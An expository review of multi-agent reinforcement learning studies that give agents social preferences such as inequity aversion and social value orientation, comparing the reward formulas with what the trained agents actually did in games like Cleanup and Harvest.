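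Whenever the other party can act, an agent's choice may reflect its beliefs about that party as well as its own preferences. An agent that forages in the Stag Hunt with a penalty of −2 may be selfish and 70% sure that its partner will hunt, or prosocial and only 30% sure. Similarly, in a repeated game, a selfish agent may cooperate to avoid later retaliation. It could then stop cooperating in the last round, or with a partner that never retaliates, even though its preferences have not changed.

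Some formulas look different but are equivalent. Chen and colleagues note that another published model of altruism, which puts a weight of ξ on the other players' costs and $1-\xi$ on a player's own, is the same as theirs for ξ up to 0.5 if $\alpha = \xi/(1-\xi)$. Such formulas rank all outcomes identically, so no choice can distinguish them.

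## Simulations with agents that dislike unequal rewards

In a simulation, the researcher knows the reward formula and can check whether trained agents do what it rewards. Hughes and colleagues did this for inequity aversion in the games Cleanup and Harvest. They trained envious agents, which are penalized with weight α for earning less than others, and guilty agents, which are penalized with weight β for earning more.

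The weights that worked best, α = 5 and β = 0.05, have a larger effect than their values suggest, because an apple stays in the fading running total for many steps and the resulting inequality reduces the agent's reward at each one. Suppose the totals shrink by a tenth per step, and one agent eats an apple while nobody else does. Guilt reduces its reward by β at that step, 0.9β at the next, 0.81β at the one after, and about 10β in all. With β = 0.05, the agent loses about 0.5 points for an apple worth 1, so the apple is still worth eating. With β = 0.6, it loses about 6 points, unless the others soon catch up. In a single round of a game defined by a payoff table, it would lose only 0.6 points. The same weight therefore specifies a much stronger preference in a grid game than in a payoff-table game.

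### Three games with a button

Hughes and colleagues built three small games to test whether agents behave as the formula predicts. Two agents collect apples in separate rooms, and one agent has a button.

| Game | Apples at the start | What the button does | Who pressed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictate apples | All in the left room | Sends the left agent's remaining apples to the right room | Guilty agents |
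| Give apples | Twice as many on the left | Adds apples on the right, at no cost to the left agent | Guilty agents |
| Take apples | Twice as many on the left | Lets the right agent remove the left agent's remaining apples | Envious agents |

Selfish agents have no reason to press the button in any of these games, and the selfish learners did not press it. Guilty agents pressed it even in Dictate apples, where they could only lose apples by doing so. Envious agents pressed it in Take apples, although they gained nothing to eat. Each press narrowed the difference that the formula penalises, so the behaviour matched the preference, at least in direction. However, the frequency of presses is a coarse measure, because an agent should eat half the apples in Dictate apples and then send the rest to finish level, but one that sent them all immediately would also count as pressing.

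### Guilt in Cleanup, envy in Harvest

The effect of each aversion differed between the five-agent games. In Cleanup, when all five agents were guilty, two of them cleaned the river steadily and the group earned a high collective return. In Harvest, guilty agents did only slightly better than selfish ones. Envy did not help in Cleanup, but in Harvest one envious agent among the five was enough to greatly increase the number of apples eaten and spread the eating over more of the episode.

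Hughes and colleagues attribute the difference to what an agent can do to reduce its penalty. In Cleanup, a guilty agent soon learns that cleaning is the quickest way to stop being ahead, because clean water produces apples for the others. An envious agent can fine the agents in the orchard, but a fine does not make cleaning more attractive to them. In Harvest, agents must leave apples unpicked. The guilt penalty is a noisy signal there because it depends on the exact layout of the apples, which changes constantly, whereas a fine arrives just when an agent is taking too much.

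The envious agent in Harvest does what its formula rewards, so there is no behaviour gap. With α = 5, an agent that is ten apples behind one other agent and level with the other three loses 12.5 points at that step. If it hits the leader, it avoids that loss but gives up 1 point for the hit and another 3.75 for falling 1 point behind the other three. But every hit takes 51 points from the group, and Hughes and colleagues report that fines consumed a huge part of what the group gathered. A designer who counted apples eaten would call this a success, but one who expected the collective return to rise by as much would find an outcome gap.

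Guilt wastes nothing on fines, but it needs most of the population to be guilty. Hughes and colleagues admit that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable", since a selfish agent can stay in the orchard while the guilty ones clean. They also give a short argument for why guilt needs company. Suppose that in the short term a cooperator earns $c$ and a defector earns a larger amount $d$. If a share $p$ of the group cooperates and guilt has strength $g$, a guilty defector's payoff is

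$$d - g\,p\,(d-c).$$

This falls below $c$ only if $gp > 1$. With $g = 2$, guilt makes defection the worse choice only when more than half of the group is already cooperating. Early in training, Cleanup tends to produce several cooperators, so guilt can have an effect. In Harvest, agents first learn to grab apples, so guilt has little effect, but an envious agent has plenty of targets to fine. The argument about fines assumes that they fall mainly on defectors.

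### Late penalties

Hughes and colleagues also tested what happened when the penalties came late. Guilt then no longer helped in Cleanup, and envy no longer protected the apples in Harvest. They conclude that inequity aversion works partly as an early warning. The damage from overpicking or neglecting the river appears long after the act, which makes the two hard for a learning algorithm to connect, but the penalty for pulling ahead normally comes at once.

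The delay postpones the penalty for inequality, but the same inequalities are still penalised. An agent that was good enough at maximising its objective would trace the late penalty back to its cause and behave much as before. These agents did not, so the delay created a behaviour gap. The good results in Cleanup and Harvest therefore depend on the penalty's timing happening to suit the learner's limitations, which a designer could not tell from the formula.

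### Equality without more cleaning

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) retested inequity-averse agents in pairs in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*. In a hard version of Cleanup, where the cleaning action fails half the time, both agents became cleaners in only 2 of 10 training runs. Only one agent did in seven runs, and neither did in the remaining run. With the normal cleaning action, both agents cleaned in 3 of 10 runs.

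Yet inequity aversion did make rewards more equal. In the hard game, the inequity-averse pairs averaged 0.60 and the selfish pairs 0.34 on a version of the equality score that runs from 0 to 1 for two agents. These scores mean reward splits of about 70:30 and 83:17. The inequity-averse agents cleaned no more than the selfish ones (17% of steps against 18%). Wei and colleagues found that the agent in the orchard mainly left some apples for its partner, which satisfies a dislike of inequality at least as well as cleaning does. If the designer wanted the agents to share the work, the specification is at fault, because its formula compares rewards and doesn't include labour.

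Wei and colleagues then trained agents on a formula that combines concern for the other agent's reward with a preference for equal rewards. Both agents became cleaners in 9 of 10 runs of the hard game. When they varied the two parts separately, more concern for the other agent's reward increased total cleaning, while a stronger preference for equal rewards spread the cleaning more evenly without increasing it.

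In Harvest, inequity-averse pairs collected fewer points per step than selfish pairs (0.43 against 0.49) and divided them slightly less equally. Hughes and colleagues, by contrast, found that inequity aversion improved results. Their groups were larger and they used a different learning algorithm, so this result does not refute theirs, but it suggests that the benefit is fragile.

### Agents that cannot see each other's rewards

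The agents of Hughes and colleagues can see every agent's running total of rewards, which agents outside a simulation usually could not do. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, removed this information. During training, each agent sees what the others observe and do, but receives only its own reward. It learns from experience to predict its own reward, then estimates the others' rewards in the same way. If it earns 1 point for eating an apple, it assumes that another agent eating an apple earns 1 point too.

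Mohamed and colleagues use these estimates to model three social preferences. Benevolent agents gain when the others' average outcome rises, SVO agents maximise a weighted sum of their own and the others' outcomes, and inequity-averse agents follow the formula of Hughes and colleagues. One method of applying these preferences adds the social term to the reward. The other changes only the policy update, so that an action gains credit when the others do well. Some versions also add a look-ahead, which is the agent's own forecast of what it would go on to earn in the other agent's position.

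For comparison, Mohamed and colleagues trained selfish agents and agents that read the others' true rewards. They tuned each type's settings on three random seeds, froze them, and trained new agents on eight held-out seeds. This keeps them from reporting a lucky tuning run as their result. Because of the tuning, the strength of each preference is the value that scored best, rather than one a designer chose for its meaning.

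The simulations used Cleanup with five agents, the Commons Harvest version of Harvest with seven, and a shorter game called Escape Room. In Escape Room, a door opens if enough agents pull a lever at the same time. An agent loses 1 point for each pull, and every agent at the open door gains 10. With five agents, three must pull, which leaves two at the door, so the best possible total is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17. Selfish agents never learn to pull, because pulling only benefits other agents.

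The table gives average returns for the other two games, using the settings with the highest collective return. The rows marked "estimated" show results from the policy-update method for benevolent and SVO agents, and from the reward method with the look-ahead for inequity-averse agents.

| Agents | Cleanup, total | Cleanup, poorest agent | Commons Harvest, total | Commons Harvest, poorest agent |
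|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 1 |
| Benevolent, estimated | 1,286 | 83 | 416 | 9 |
| SVO, true rewards | 1,405 | 5 | 744 | 3 |
| SVO, estimated | 1,205 | 84 | 213 | 24 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Inequity-averse, estimated | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0 |

### Who cleans the river

The benevolent agents with true rewards collected 1,530 apples in Cleanup, but their poorest agent got nothing. The two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, while the richest ate a third of the apples and hardly cleaned. This outcome is compatible with the agents' specification, which does not depend on how rewards are divided among the other agents. If the designer wanted every agent to eat, the specification left that out.

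The inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards collected 1,353 apples, about 12% fewer, and each agent ate roughly a fifth of them. They also shared the cleaning, but less evenly. The two lowest earners did 51% of it, when an equal split would be 40%. The formula has no term for work, but the agents can't all eat equally if one of them spends the whole episode at the river.

Inequity-averse agents that read the true rewards did worse, with 964 apples. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the running totals caused this. An agent that has just cleaned looks poor, even though apples will soon grow for it, so an agent that has just eaten looks unfairly rich. When the penalty for being ahead was strong, agents with true rewards harvested nothing on any of the tuning seeds, so tuning settled on a weak penalty. With the fading rate used earlier, any β above 0.1 makes an agent worse off if it alone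 eats an apple. Agents that leave the orchard untouched then have equal rewards and none gains by eating first, so they can all harvest nothing without any behaviour gap.

The look-ahead counts the cleaner's future apples, and adding it doubled the harvest of the inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards. Their advantage over the agents with true rewards therefore need not come from hiding the rewards. The two types also differ in their look-ahead and tuned weights, and Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their explanation directly. The ranking also depends on group size. In groups of three, the agents with true rewards collected more apples, 820 against 664, and their poorest agent was better off. In groups of seven, they collected 345, against 1,006 for the agents with estimated rewards.

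### Equality within an episode and across episodes

Guilty agents solved Escape Room with either kind of information, reaching the full 17 points. The formula explains why an agent might pull the lever. If two others pull in vain while it does nothing, it is ahead of them by 1 point, then by nearly 2, and so on. With a guilt weight of 1, as these agents had, the guilt penalty soon exceeds the 1 point the agent would lose by pulling.

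But the same three agents gave up points for the lever in every episode, and the same two finished with 10 points each. The running totals reset to zero each episode, so the agents' guilt never takes earlier episodes into account. A designer who wanted fairness over the agents' whole history therefore specified only fairness within each episode.

Mohamed and colleagues gave the agents a record of every agent's estimated returns from past episodes and reduced the gains of any agent that had been ahead. In the five-agent group, all the agents then left through the door in a fair share of episodes, on all eight seeds. The poorest agent gained 1.27 points per episode instead of losing 1, but the total fell to 13.1. The agents had no way to agree on whose turn it was. Each pulled at the first step with a probability of about 0.35, and exactly three of them pulled only 18% of the time, the rate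 expected if they chose independently.

### The collapse in Commons Harvest

In Commons Harvest, inequity-averse agents with true rewards had an average total reward of −1,935. Only the punishment beam can push the total below zero, and a group that ate nothing would need about 38 hits in an episode to lose that much. Results varied widely between seeds, with a 95% interval extending 4,576 points either side of the average. The geometric mean of the agents' returns, with losses counted as zero, was only 0.2 with a narrow interval, so the agents gathered almost nothing on any seed, even in runs without much fighting.

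This is the opposite of what Hughes and colleagues found with the same preference in their Harvest, where envy led agents to eat more apples. The new game has seven agents instead of five, a different map and another learning algorithm. In both studies the formula rewards an agent for firing at those well ahead of it. The threat of fines taught the others restraint in Hughes and colleagues' study, but in the new game the firing ended in fights or idleness. Nobody tested whether a single agent could have done better by not firing, so it is unclear whether these groups reached a bad equilibrium or failed to learn. The designer would face a large outcome gap in either case.

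Benevolent agents with true rewards avoided the fighting, but one of them took about 560 of the group's 657 apples. The control agents make it harder to treat these figures as evidence of social preferences. Mohamed and colleagues gave these agents an extra reward term that only rescales their own reward. Together they collected 302 apples, and their poorest agent got 31, more than the poorest agent in any group with a social preference. In this game, a fairly even division can therefore arise among agents whose rewards don't depend on how the others do.

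### When agents see only part of the map

Mohamed and colleagues then limited each agent's view in Cleanup to the 15 by 15 squares around it. The inequity-averse agents that had shared evenly now collected no apples, while versions with memory collected about 400. Benevolent agents that used estimates in the policy update still collected about 1,280, almost exactly as many as before.

Two tests suggested that the look-ahead was the cause. Removing it raised the number of apples collected from none to 111 for inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards, and from none to 573 for agents with true rewards. The reward estimates were not the cause, since their correlation with the true rewards stayed at 0.98 to 0.99. The look-ahead requires an agent to forecast earnings from another agent's window, which may show a part of the map that the agent has never learned to value from that position.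 Mohamed and colleagues conclude that the agents then react to inequalities that do not exist.

The social term no longer measured inequality as its designer meant it, although the formula was the same one that gave the most even results in the full-view game. This kind of error does more harm under inequity aversion than under benevolence, because an inequity-averse agent loses reward every time it perceives a difference that isn't real, if the difference is in a direction it is averse to.

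### When an apple is worth more to some agents

Equal numbers of apples give equal rewards only if an apple is worth the same to every agent. In another test, Mohamed and colleagues made an apple worth 2 points to two of the five Cleanup agents. The inequity-averse agents with estimates still ate nearly equal numbers of apples, so those two finished with about twice the reward of the others. Each agent valued everyone's apples at its own rate, so the division was fair by its own estimates.

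Agents that could read the true rewards did not correct this. The high-value agents among them still ate about as many apples as the rest. Their tuned penalty for being ahead was weak, so they may have been following the formula. A stronger penalty would give a clearer test, but Mohamed and colleagues did not run one.

*Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) found worse effects when ten Harvest agents received unequal rewards. Five earned 0.5 points per apple and five earned 1.5. Under inequity aversion, the low earners fell behind, incurred heavy penalties and stopped moving, leaving the remaining apples to the high earners. Standing still earns nothing and does not reduce the inequality, so this looks like a behaviour gap: constant penalties kept the agents from learning the actions that would have reduced those penalties.

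Agents with a 45° target angle, which also rewards an even split, kept moving, but the low earners aimed their beams at the high earners. As in the original Harvest, a hit removes its target from play for a time, so a low earner can catch up. This behavior follows the specification closely, and it punishes agents for earning more even if they have taken no more than their share of apples.

Demir and colleagues responded by changing what the agents compare. They rescaled each agent's running total to show where it falls between the lowest and highest totals that agent has had so far in the episode, so two agents that are each earning as much as they can count as equal. They also let agents exchange estimates only with those in view, and allowed the weight of the social term to differ between agents. With these changes, both types of agent took an active part in Harvest, and high earners were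 no longer targeted. The improvement comes from a different idea of fairness, under which two agents can count as equal even when one earns three times as much as the other.

### Taking the weight of guilt from people

All of these studies tune the weights to improve the group's results. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, instead tried to measure the weight in people. They used data from 40 participants who chose between a safe payment and a lottery, sometimes for themselves and a partner, and regularly rated their happiness. They estimated how much more a partner's bad outcome lowered a participant's happiness when the participant had made the choice than when the partner had. They then used this estimate, 1.118, as the guilt weight $w$ for two artificial agents facing similar lotteries. An agent that picks the lottery loses $w$ times the amount by which its partner's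 payment falls short of the lottery's average.

| Guilt weight | Safe choices |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1% |
| 0.5 | 15.0% |
| 1 | 39.8% |
| 1.118 | 45.9% |
| People choosing for themselves and a partner | 48.4% |

The match with people is close, but it is weak evidence that the measured weight is the right one. The weight's standard error is 7.39, so the data are also compatible with no guilt or with a weight several times as large. The weight measures a change in happiness on a scale from 0 to 100, and it may not mean the same thing when it multiplies a shortfall in payment. Mehta and Shah also trained each version of the agents only once.

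The percentages are also not enough to determine whether the agents followed their formula. In a typical lottery, the two possible payments are about 15 points above and below the average. The partner falls 15 points short half the time, which lowers the lottery's value to a guilty agent by $7.5w$ points. The agent should therefore take the safe payment only when it exceeds the lottery's average minus $7.5w$. Agents could match the human rate of safe choices while often playing it safe when the rule favours the lottery, so a check for a behaviour gap would have to compare each choice with the rule.

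## Simulations with agents given a social value orientation

A designer can specify a social value orientation (SVO) as a target angle for the division of rewards, then compare it with the division the agent produces. McKee and colleagues did this in HarvestPatch and Cleanup, using the formula that penalises an agent in proportion to its distance from the target.

The agents trained in populations of 30, each with its own policy. Five were drawn at random for every episode, so no agent could rely on having the same partners. For each game, 12 populations were homogeneous, meaning all 30 agents had the same target: 0° (selfish) in four populations, 45° (prosocial) in four and 90° (altruistic) in four. Another 80 populations per game were heterogeneous, and each agent's target came from a normal distribution with a mean between 15° and 75° and a standard deviation between 5.6° and 11.3°.

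### Target angles and observed angles

McKee and colleagues tested whether agents followed their targets in one heterogeneous population per game, chosen from those that had performed well. Both populations had a mean target of 75° and a standard deviation of 7.5°. Over 100 episodes, agents with higher targets had higher reward angles, meaning that more of the reward went to the others. Each extra degree of target was associated with 1.51 extra degrees of observed angle in HarvestPatch and 2.08 in Cleanup. The fitted lines lay below the line of perfect agreement, so the agents acted somewhat more selfishly than specified.

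If results matched targets perfectly, the slope would be 1. Because the slopes are steeper than that, agents with low targets miss by more than agents with high ones. In HarvestPatch, an agent with a target of 65° falls about 10° further short than one with a target of 85°. In Cleanup, the difference is about 22°.

Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, because five agents cannot all have a reward angle of 75°. The agent that collects the most apples has at least as many as the others do on average, so its angle is at most 45°. Four agents can reach 75° only if the fifth collects about 12 times as much as each of them, which gives the fifth an angle of about 5°. The average angle in a group of five is at most 72°, which occurs when one agent collects everything. A designer who gives every agent a target near 75° has therefore set targets that the group cannot meet, even if every agent tries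 to meet its own.

The agents' actions also matched their SVO targets. In HarvestPatch, agents with a higher SVO more often spared the last apple in a patch and kept further away from other agents, which stops a patch from being stripped. In Cleanup, agents with a higher SVO removed more waste, about 1.7 more units per episode for each additional degree of SVO. They also left for the river while they could still see apples in the orchard.

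These counts matter because the reward angle also depends on the other agents. An agent that is bad at finding apples ends up with a high angle even if it has no concern for others, but lack of skill would not make it clean more. The evidence is still narrow because it comes from one successful population per game, and nearly all the targets lay between 60° and 90°. It does not show whether agents with a target of 20° would behave differently from agents with a target of 40°.

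### What the populations earned

The table gives the average results for all the populations. Each total appears to be the sum of all 30 agents' mean returns, since it would not otherwise fit the median returns McKee and colleagues report.

| Population | HarvestPatch, total | HarvestPatch, equality | Cleanup, total | Cleanup, equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
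| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 15° | 553 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Mixed, mean 30° | 659 | 0.94 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The 45° agents look like a success in HarvestPatch, where they divided their apples almost equally. In Cleanup, 30 of them collected about one apple in total. Their formula rewards an even split and has no term for cleaning, so an agent that goes to the river gives up apples without getting closer to an even split, unless another agent has fewer apples than it does. A designer who chose 45° because it sounds cooperative would get almost the same result in Cleanup as one who chose selfish agents.

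### Workers and consumers

The altruists earned far more than the other homogeneous populations, but a minority of them received nearly all of the reward. Their equality score was 0.29, which is what a population would get if about three in ten agents shared all the apples evenly and the rest had none. McKee and colleagues explain that most of the altruists satisfied their social preference by becoming workers, who left apples for others or cleaned the river. The rest became consumers and ate what the workers made available, although each had a target of 90° and was supposed to want everything to go to the others.

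This solves the problem of apples going unpicked, since apples have no value to altruists unless somebody eats them. But the shared specification does not assign the roles, and McKee and colleagues note that such agents keep to their roles even when the composition of the group changes radically. If nine of the 30 altruists were consumers, about 14% of randomly drawn groups would contain no consumers, and nobody in those groups would eat.

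The shape of the penalty helps explain why the agents went to extremes. Suppose an altruist's four companions collect 200 apples between them in HarvestPatch, at a steady rate over the 1,000 steps. With this game's weight $w$ of 0.2, the formula gives the value of different amounts to the altruist (original calculation).

| Apples the altruist eats | Its reward angle | Penalty | Value to the altruist |
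|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 79° | 39 | −29 |
| 50 | 45° | 157 | −107 |
| 200 | 14° | 265 | −65 |
| 300 | 9° | 281 | 19 |

An altruist does worst by eating a moderate number of apples. The first few change the angle a lot, so the penalty for eating them exceeds their reward, but once the agent has most of the apples, eating another adds almost no penalty. An altruist should therefore eat either nothing or as much as it can.

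Whether the consumers had a behaviour gap depends on how much they ate. If nine agents shared the 1,553 apples, each had about 170, too few to make up for the penalty if their companions collected 200. They would have done better to eat nothing and leave the apples to another consumer in the group. However, an agent that cut back gradually from 170 apples would lose value at first, so a learning algorithm that changes behaviour in small steps could easily keep it eating that many.

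The split also occurs under a different formula. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, were mainly studying agents rewarded for influencing each other's actions, but they also trained five agents that each maximised

$$r_i + \eta\sum_{j\neq i} r_j,$$

where $r_i$ is the agent's own reward and η is the weight it puts on each of the others' rewards. The best value of η was 0.85 in both Cleanup and Harvest, so an agent valued another's apple almost as much as its own. This is equivalent to an SVO of about 74° under the weighted sum. The agents earned more in total than selfish ones, but among all the settings that Jaques and colleagues tried in Cleanup, no solution worth more than 20 points gave every agent a return above zero.

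These agents behaved consistently with their formula. At η = 0.85, moving an apple from one agent to another changes the value of the outcome only slightly for those two and not at all for the other three, so having one agent clean permanently does not make the outcome worse for the group under that formula.

Jaques and colleagues found a similar effect in Harvest for a different reason. Sometimes one agent failed to learn to collect apples, and the group's total rose because one fewer agent was depleting the orchard. Judged by the total alone, such a group would have looked like the most cooperative one. Jaques and colleagues excluded these training runs from their main results, as Hughes and colleagues had done.

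### Does the mixture help?

The heterogeneous populations with a mean of 75° got the best result in Cleanup, collecting 1,939 apples and dividing them fairly evenly. McKee and colleagues conclude that diverse preferences helped the agents avoid the split into workers and consumers. Median returns in Cleanup were 14.4 for the heterogeneous populations and 4.2 for the homogeneous ones. In HarvestPatch, the medians were 27.8 and 15.8.

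But the mixed and homogeneous populations differed in their average targets as well as in their diversity. McKee and colleagues trained no homogeneous population at 75°, so the 75° mixture may have succeeded because of its average rather than its spread. A target of 75° gives an agent some incentive to collect apples for itself, which may be enough to prevent the extremes seen at 90°. At 45°, the only average they shared, the mixed population earned 6 apples in Cleanup and 764 in HarvestPatch, compared with 1 and 666 for the homogeneous population. In both games, the standard deviation across the mixed populations was larger than this difference.

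Comparisons within the heterogeneous populations support the same conclusion. A high average target clearly helped in both games, but the evidence that diversity itself helped is weaker. In HarvestPatch, a wider spread of targets slightly raised the median return, but mainly in populations whose average target was already high. In Cleanup, McKee and colleagues found no significant effect of this kind.

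The even division of rewards in Cleanup is also inconsistent with the target angles. When five agents get equal rewards in an episode, each has a reward angle of 45°, which is 30° away from a target of 75°. Unless the agents took turns earning much more than the others from one episode to the next, the group outcome was good partly because they missed their target angles.

*From Centralized to Self-Supervised* (2023), a later comparison of training methods, again found that mixed populations did well in Cleanup, where agents divided into eaters and cleaners. It reports that the best average SVO was 75° in Cleanup but only 15° in Harvest. In McKee and colleagues' HarvestPatch, by contrast, total reward rose steadily with the average target SVO. A designer who found a good distribution of preferences in one game therefore could not assume that it would suit another, even if both games required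 restraint in harvesting apples.

*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) allows broader tests by offering the reward formula of McKee and colleagues in a suite of nine games, which trains agents at least 50 times faster than the Melting Pot baselines. The suite measures returns and also counts actions, such as cleaning river tiles and mining gold jointly. Users can give each agent its own network or use one network for all of them. The choice matters for altruists, because agents that share a single policy can take different roles only if they observe different things.

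### Different orientations in four games

Madhushani and colleagues asked whether differences in SVO change behaviour in games with other incentives. They used the weighted-sum formula and trained agents with an SVO of −15°, 0°, 60° or 75°. At −15°, an agent gives up some of its own reward to reduce the other's.

Three of the games are grid-world versions of payoff tables. Two agents collect green resources, which stand for cooperation, and red ones, which stand for defection. When one agent hits the other with a beam, each gets the payoff it would expect if both chose at random between cooperating and defecting, in proportion to the resources they hold. The Prisoner's Dilemma has the same payoffs as before. In the Stag Hunt, two cooperators get 4 each, a lone cooperator gets 0, and a defector always gets 2. In Chicken, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 0 each, while a defector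 facing a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 2.

The following thresholds are original calculations for a single round of each game. They depend on how likely the agent thinks its partner is to cooperate.

| SVO | Stag Hunt: cooperate if the chance is above | Chicken: cooperate if the chance is below | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15° | 68% | 23% | Defect |
| 0° | 50% | 50% | Defect |
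| 60° | 18% | 98% | Cooperate |
| 75° | 11% | Always cooperate | Cooperate |

In all three games, agents with a higher SVO behaved more cooperatively, as predicted, whereas four selfish agents trained in the same way for comparison all behaved alike. This is a weaker test than McKee and colleagues' comparison of angles, because it shows that the preferences had an effect in the right direction but not that they were the right size. In the Stag Hunt, for example, the formula allows all four agents to cooperate with a partner they trust and to defect against one they distrust, so how often they cooperated depended on the partners they met in training as well as their SVO.

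The fourth game, Externality Mushrooms, has five players. Eating a red mushroom rewards only the eater, a green one rewards everybody, and a blue one rewards everybody except the eater. Eating an orange mushroom takes 0.1 points from the eater and may destroy red mushrooms. Agents with a high SVO ate more of the green and blue mushrooms, while those with a low or negative SVO ate red ones and sometimes orange ones.

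### Learning from partners with different preferences

Madhushani and colleagues then froze these agents and used them as training partners for a new, selfish learner. They hoped that practice with varied partners would prepare it for unfamiliar ones. In the three games with payoff tables, the test partners included some that always cooperate, some that always defect, and some that retaliate, such as one that cooperates until the learner defects, then always defects.

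In the Stag Hunt, the learner learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. In Chicken, it learned to defect against cooperators and give way to defectors. Learners trained with selfish partners did not learn to adjust their behaviour to their partner's in this way. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, training with varied partners also produced a learner that always defected. The frozen partners in that game had learned either to cooperate or to defect regardless of what the other player did, and defection is the best response to both. The learner never met a partner that would punish it for defecting, so it had no reason to learn to reciprocate.

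The table gives the learners' scores with new partners, averaged over the tests. In each test, the best agent that Madhushani and colleagues evaluated gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

| Game | Trained with SVO partners | Trained with selfish partners | Ordinary selfish agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 | 0.850 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 | 0.723 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 | 0.754 |
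| Externality Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 | 0.660 |

Training with varied partners did not clearly help in any of the games. The learner's advantage in the Stag Hunt was 0.02, and in the other three games it scored below an ordinary selfish agent with no special training. Madhushani and colleagues point out that most test partners in Chicken tend to defect, which favours learners trained with selfish partners. They could not explain the result in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where all the learners defected but their scores still differed by about 0.04. If learners with the same strategy can differ by that much, the smaller lead in the Stag Hunt is weak evidence that conditional behaviour improves scores.

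In Externality Mushrooms, adding less skilled partners from earlier in training helped more than varying partners' social preferences. It raised the score to 0.764 with SVO partners and to 0.846 with selfish ones. Varying partners' social preferences thus made their behaviour more varied, as intended, but did not reliably produce learners that could deal with unfamiliar agents.

### Caring only about some agents

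The agents described so far give equal weight to everyone else's rewards. In *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, Gao and Ventresca (2026) placed agents in a network and added the rewards of certain neighbours to each agent's own. They trained groups of 5 to 20 agents in Harvest and Cleanup, mostly with five random seeds per network, and varied which neighbours counted. For Cleanup, they divided each agent's number of cleaning actions by the total of its cleaning actions and apples eaten, so an agent that only cleans scores 1 and an agent that only eats scores 0.

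| Whose rewards an agent adds to its own | Who cleans in Cleanup | Who eats |
|---|---|---|
| All its neighbours | At least one of the best-connected agents (shares of 0.99 to 1) | Mostly the less connected agents |
| Neighbours in the same triangle of mutual ties | Some members of each triangle (0.98 to 1) | Other members (0.01 to 0.17) and all outsiders |
| Neighbours on the way to the most central agent | Other agents, in roles that vary | The most central agent (0.01 to 0.03) |

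The star network shows most clearly how this happens. Four outer agents are connected only to the hub, and every agent adds its neighbours' rewards to its own with full weight. The hub therefore values everybody's apples equally, while each outer agent values only its own and the hub's. If an outer agent cleans the river, much of the benefit goes to agents whose rewards it does not count. In all five training runs, the hub cleaned the river and never ate an apple. Although all five agents had the same rule, the hub's position in the network left it with the whole burden.

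In the triangles, the agents again split into workers and consumers. The members had the same preference and similar positions, yet at least one became a full-time cleaner and another mostly ate. Which agent took which role varied between training runs. McKee and colleagues' study used a different formula and learning algorithm, so the split does not seem to be specific to their target angle.

The results in Harvest are harder to interpret. Well-connected agents often fired the punishment beam more than others while collecting the fewest apples. Gao and Ventresca regard this as cooperative because it protected the apples of agents the well-connected ones cared about from overpicking. But in the star network, every agent the hub can hit is one of its neighbours. The hub's own formula therefore includes the group's full loss from a hit, and the hub gains only if the hit saves more than 51 apples.

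That may be why the hub learned to punish in only two of five training runs. In the other three, it hardly fired, the outer agents fought each other, and the star had the lowest total of all the networks. The specification was identical in all five runs, so a designer could not have predicted the outcome from the formula alone.

### Orientations that change

Some researchers deliberately let agents learn their social preferences instead of fixing them in advance. In *Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations* (2023), agents learn how much of their reward to pass on to each other. In a version of Cleanup with two agents on a small map, one agent cleaned while the other ate and kept sharing its reward with the cleaner. With two earlier methods for learning to share rewards, neither agent did much cleaning and no apples grew. The cleaner had a fixed role, like the workers among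 the altruists, but unlike them it received a share of the reward. Because the orientations emerge from training, a designer has no individual target to check them against and can only judge whether the arrangement is acceptable.

In *Social Value Orientation and Integral Emotions in Multi-Agent Systems*, Collins, Houghton and Ajmeri (2023) instead let emotions temporarily override an agent's SVO. Their 300 agents follow written rules and do not learn. In each of 1,000 rounds, the agents meet in random pairs and trade coloured chips that let them move towards a goal on a small board. Selfish agents propose trades that maximise their own score, cooperative agents maximise the joint score, and altruistic agents maximise their partner's score.

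An agent's emotional state has five levels, from −1 to 1. It rises one level when the agent reaches its goal and falls one level when it doesn't. At 0, the agent follows its SVO. At 0.5, the agent has an even chance of seeking an equal outcome instead, and at 1 it always does. The chances are the same at −0.5 and −1, but the agent tries to get as far ahead of the other agent as possible. The table shows the mean scores in a population with equal numbers of each type.

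| Agents | Fixed SVO | SVO with emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 9.3 | 14.0 |
| Cooperative | 16.5 | 15.7 |
| Selfish | 21.8 | 17.2 |
| All | 15.9 | 15.7 |

Collins and colleagues expected emotions to raise the average score and reduce inequality. Inequality dropped sharply in all four populations they tested, but the average hardly changed in this one and fell slightly in two of the other three. The altruists gained most because they stopped giving way after repeated failures. In a later summary, *Human Influences on Decision Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, Collins (2025) argues that agents need to adapt this way while running, because conditions outside a simulation keep changing.

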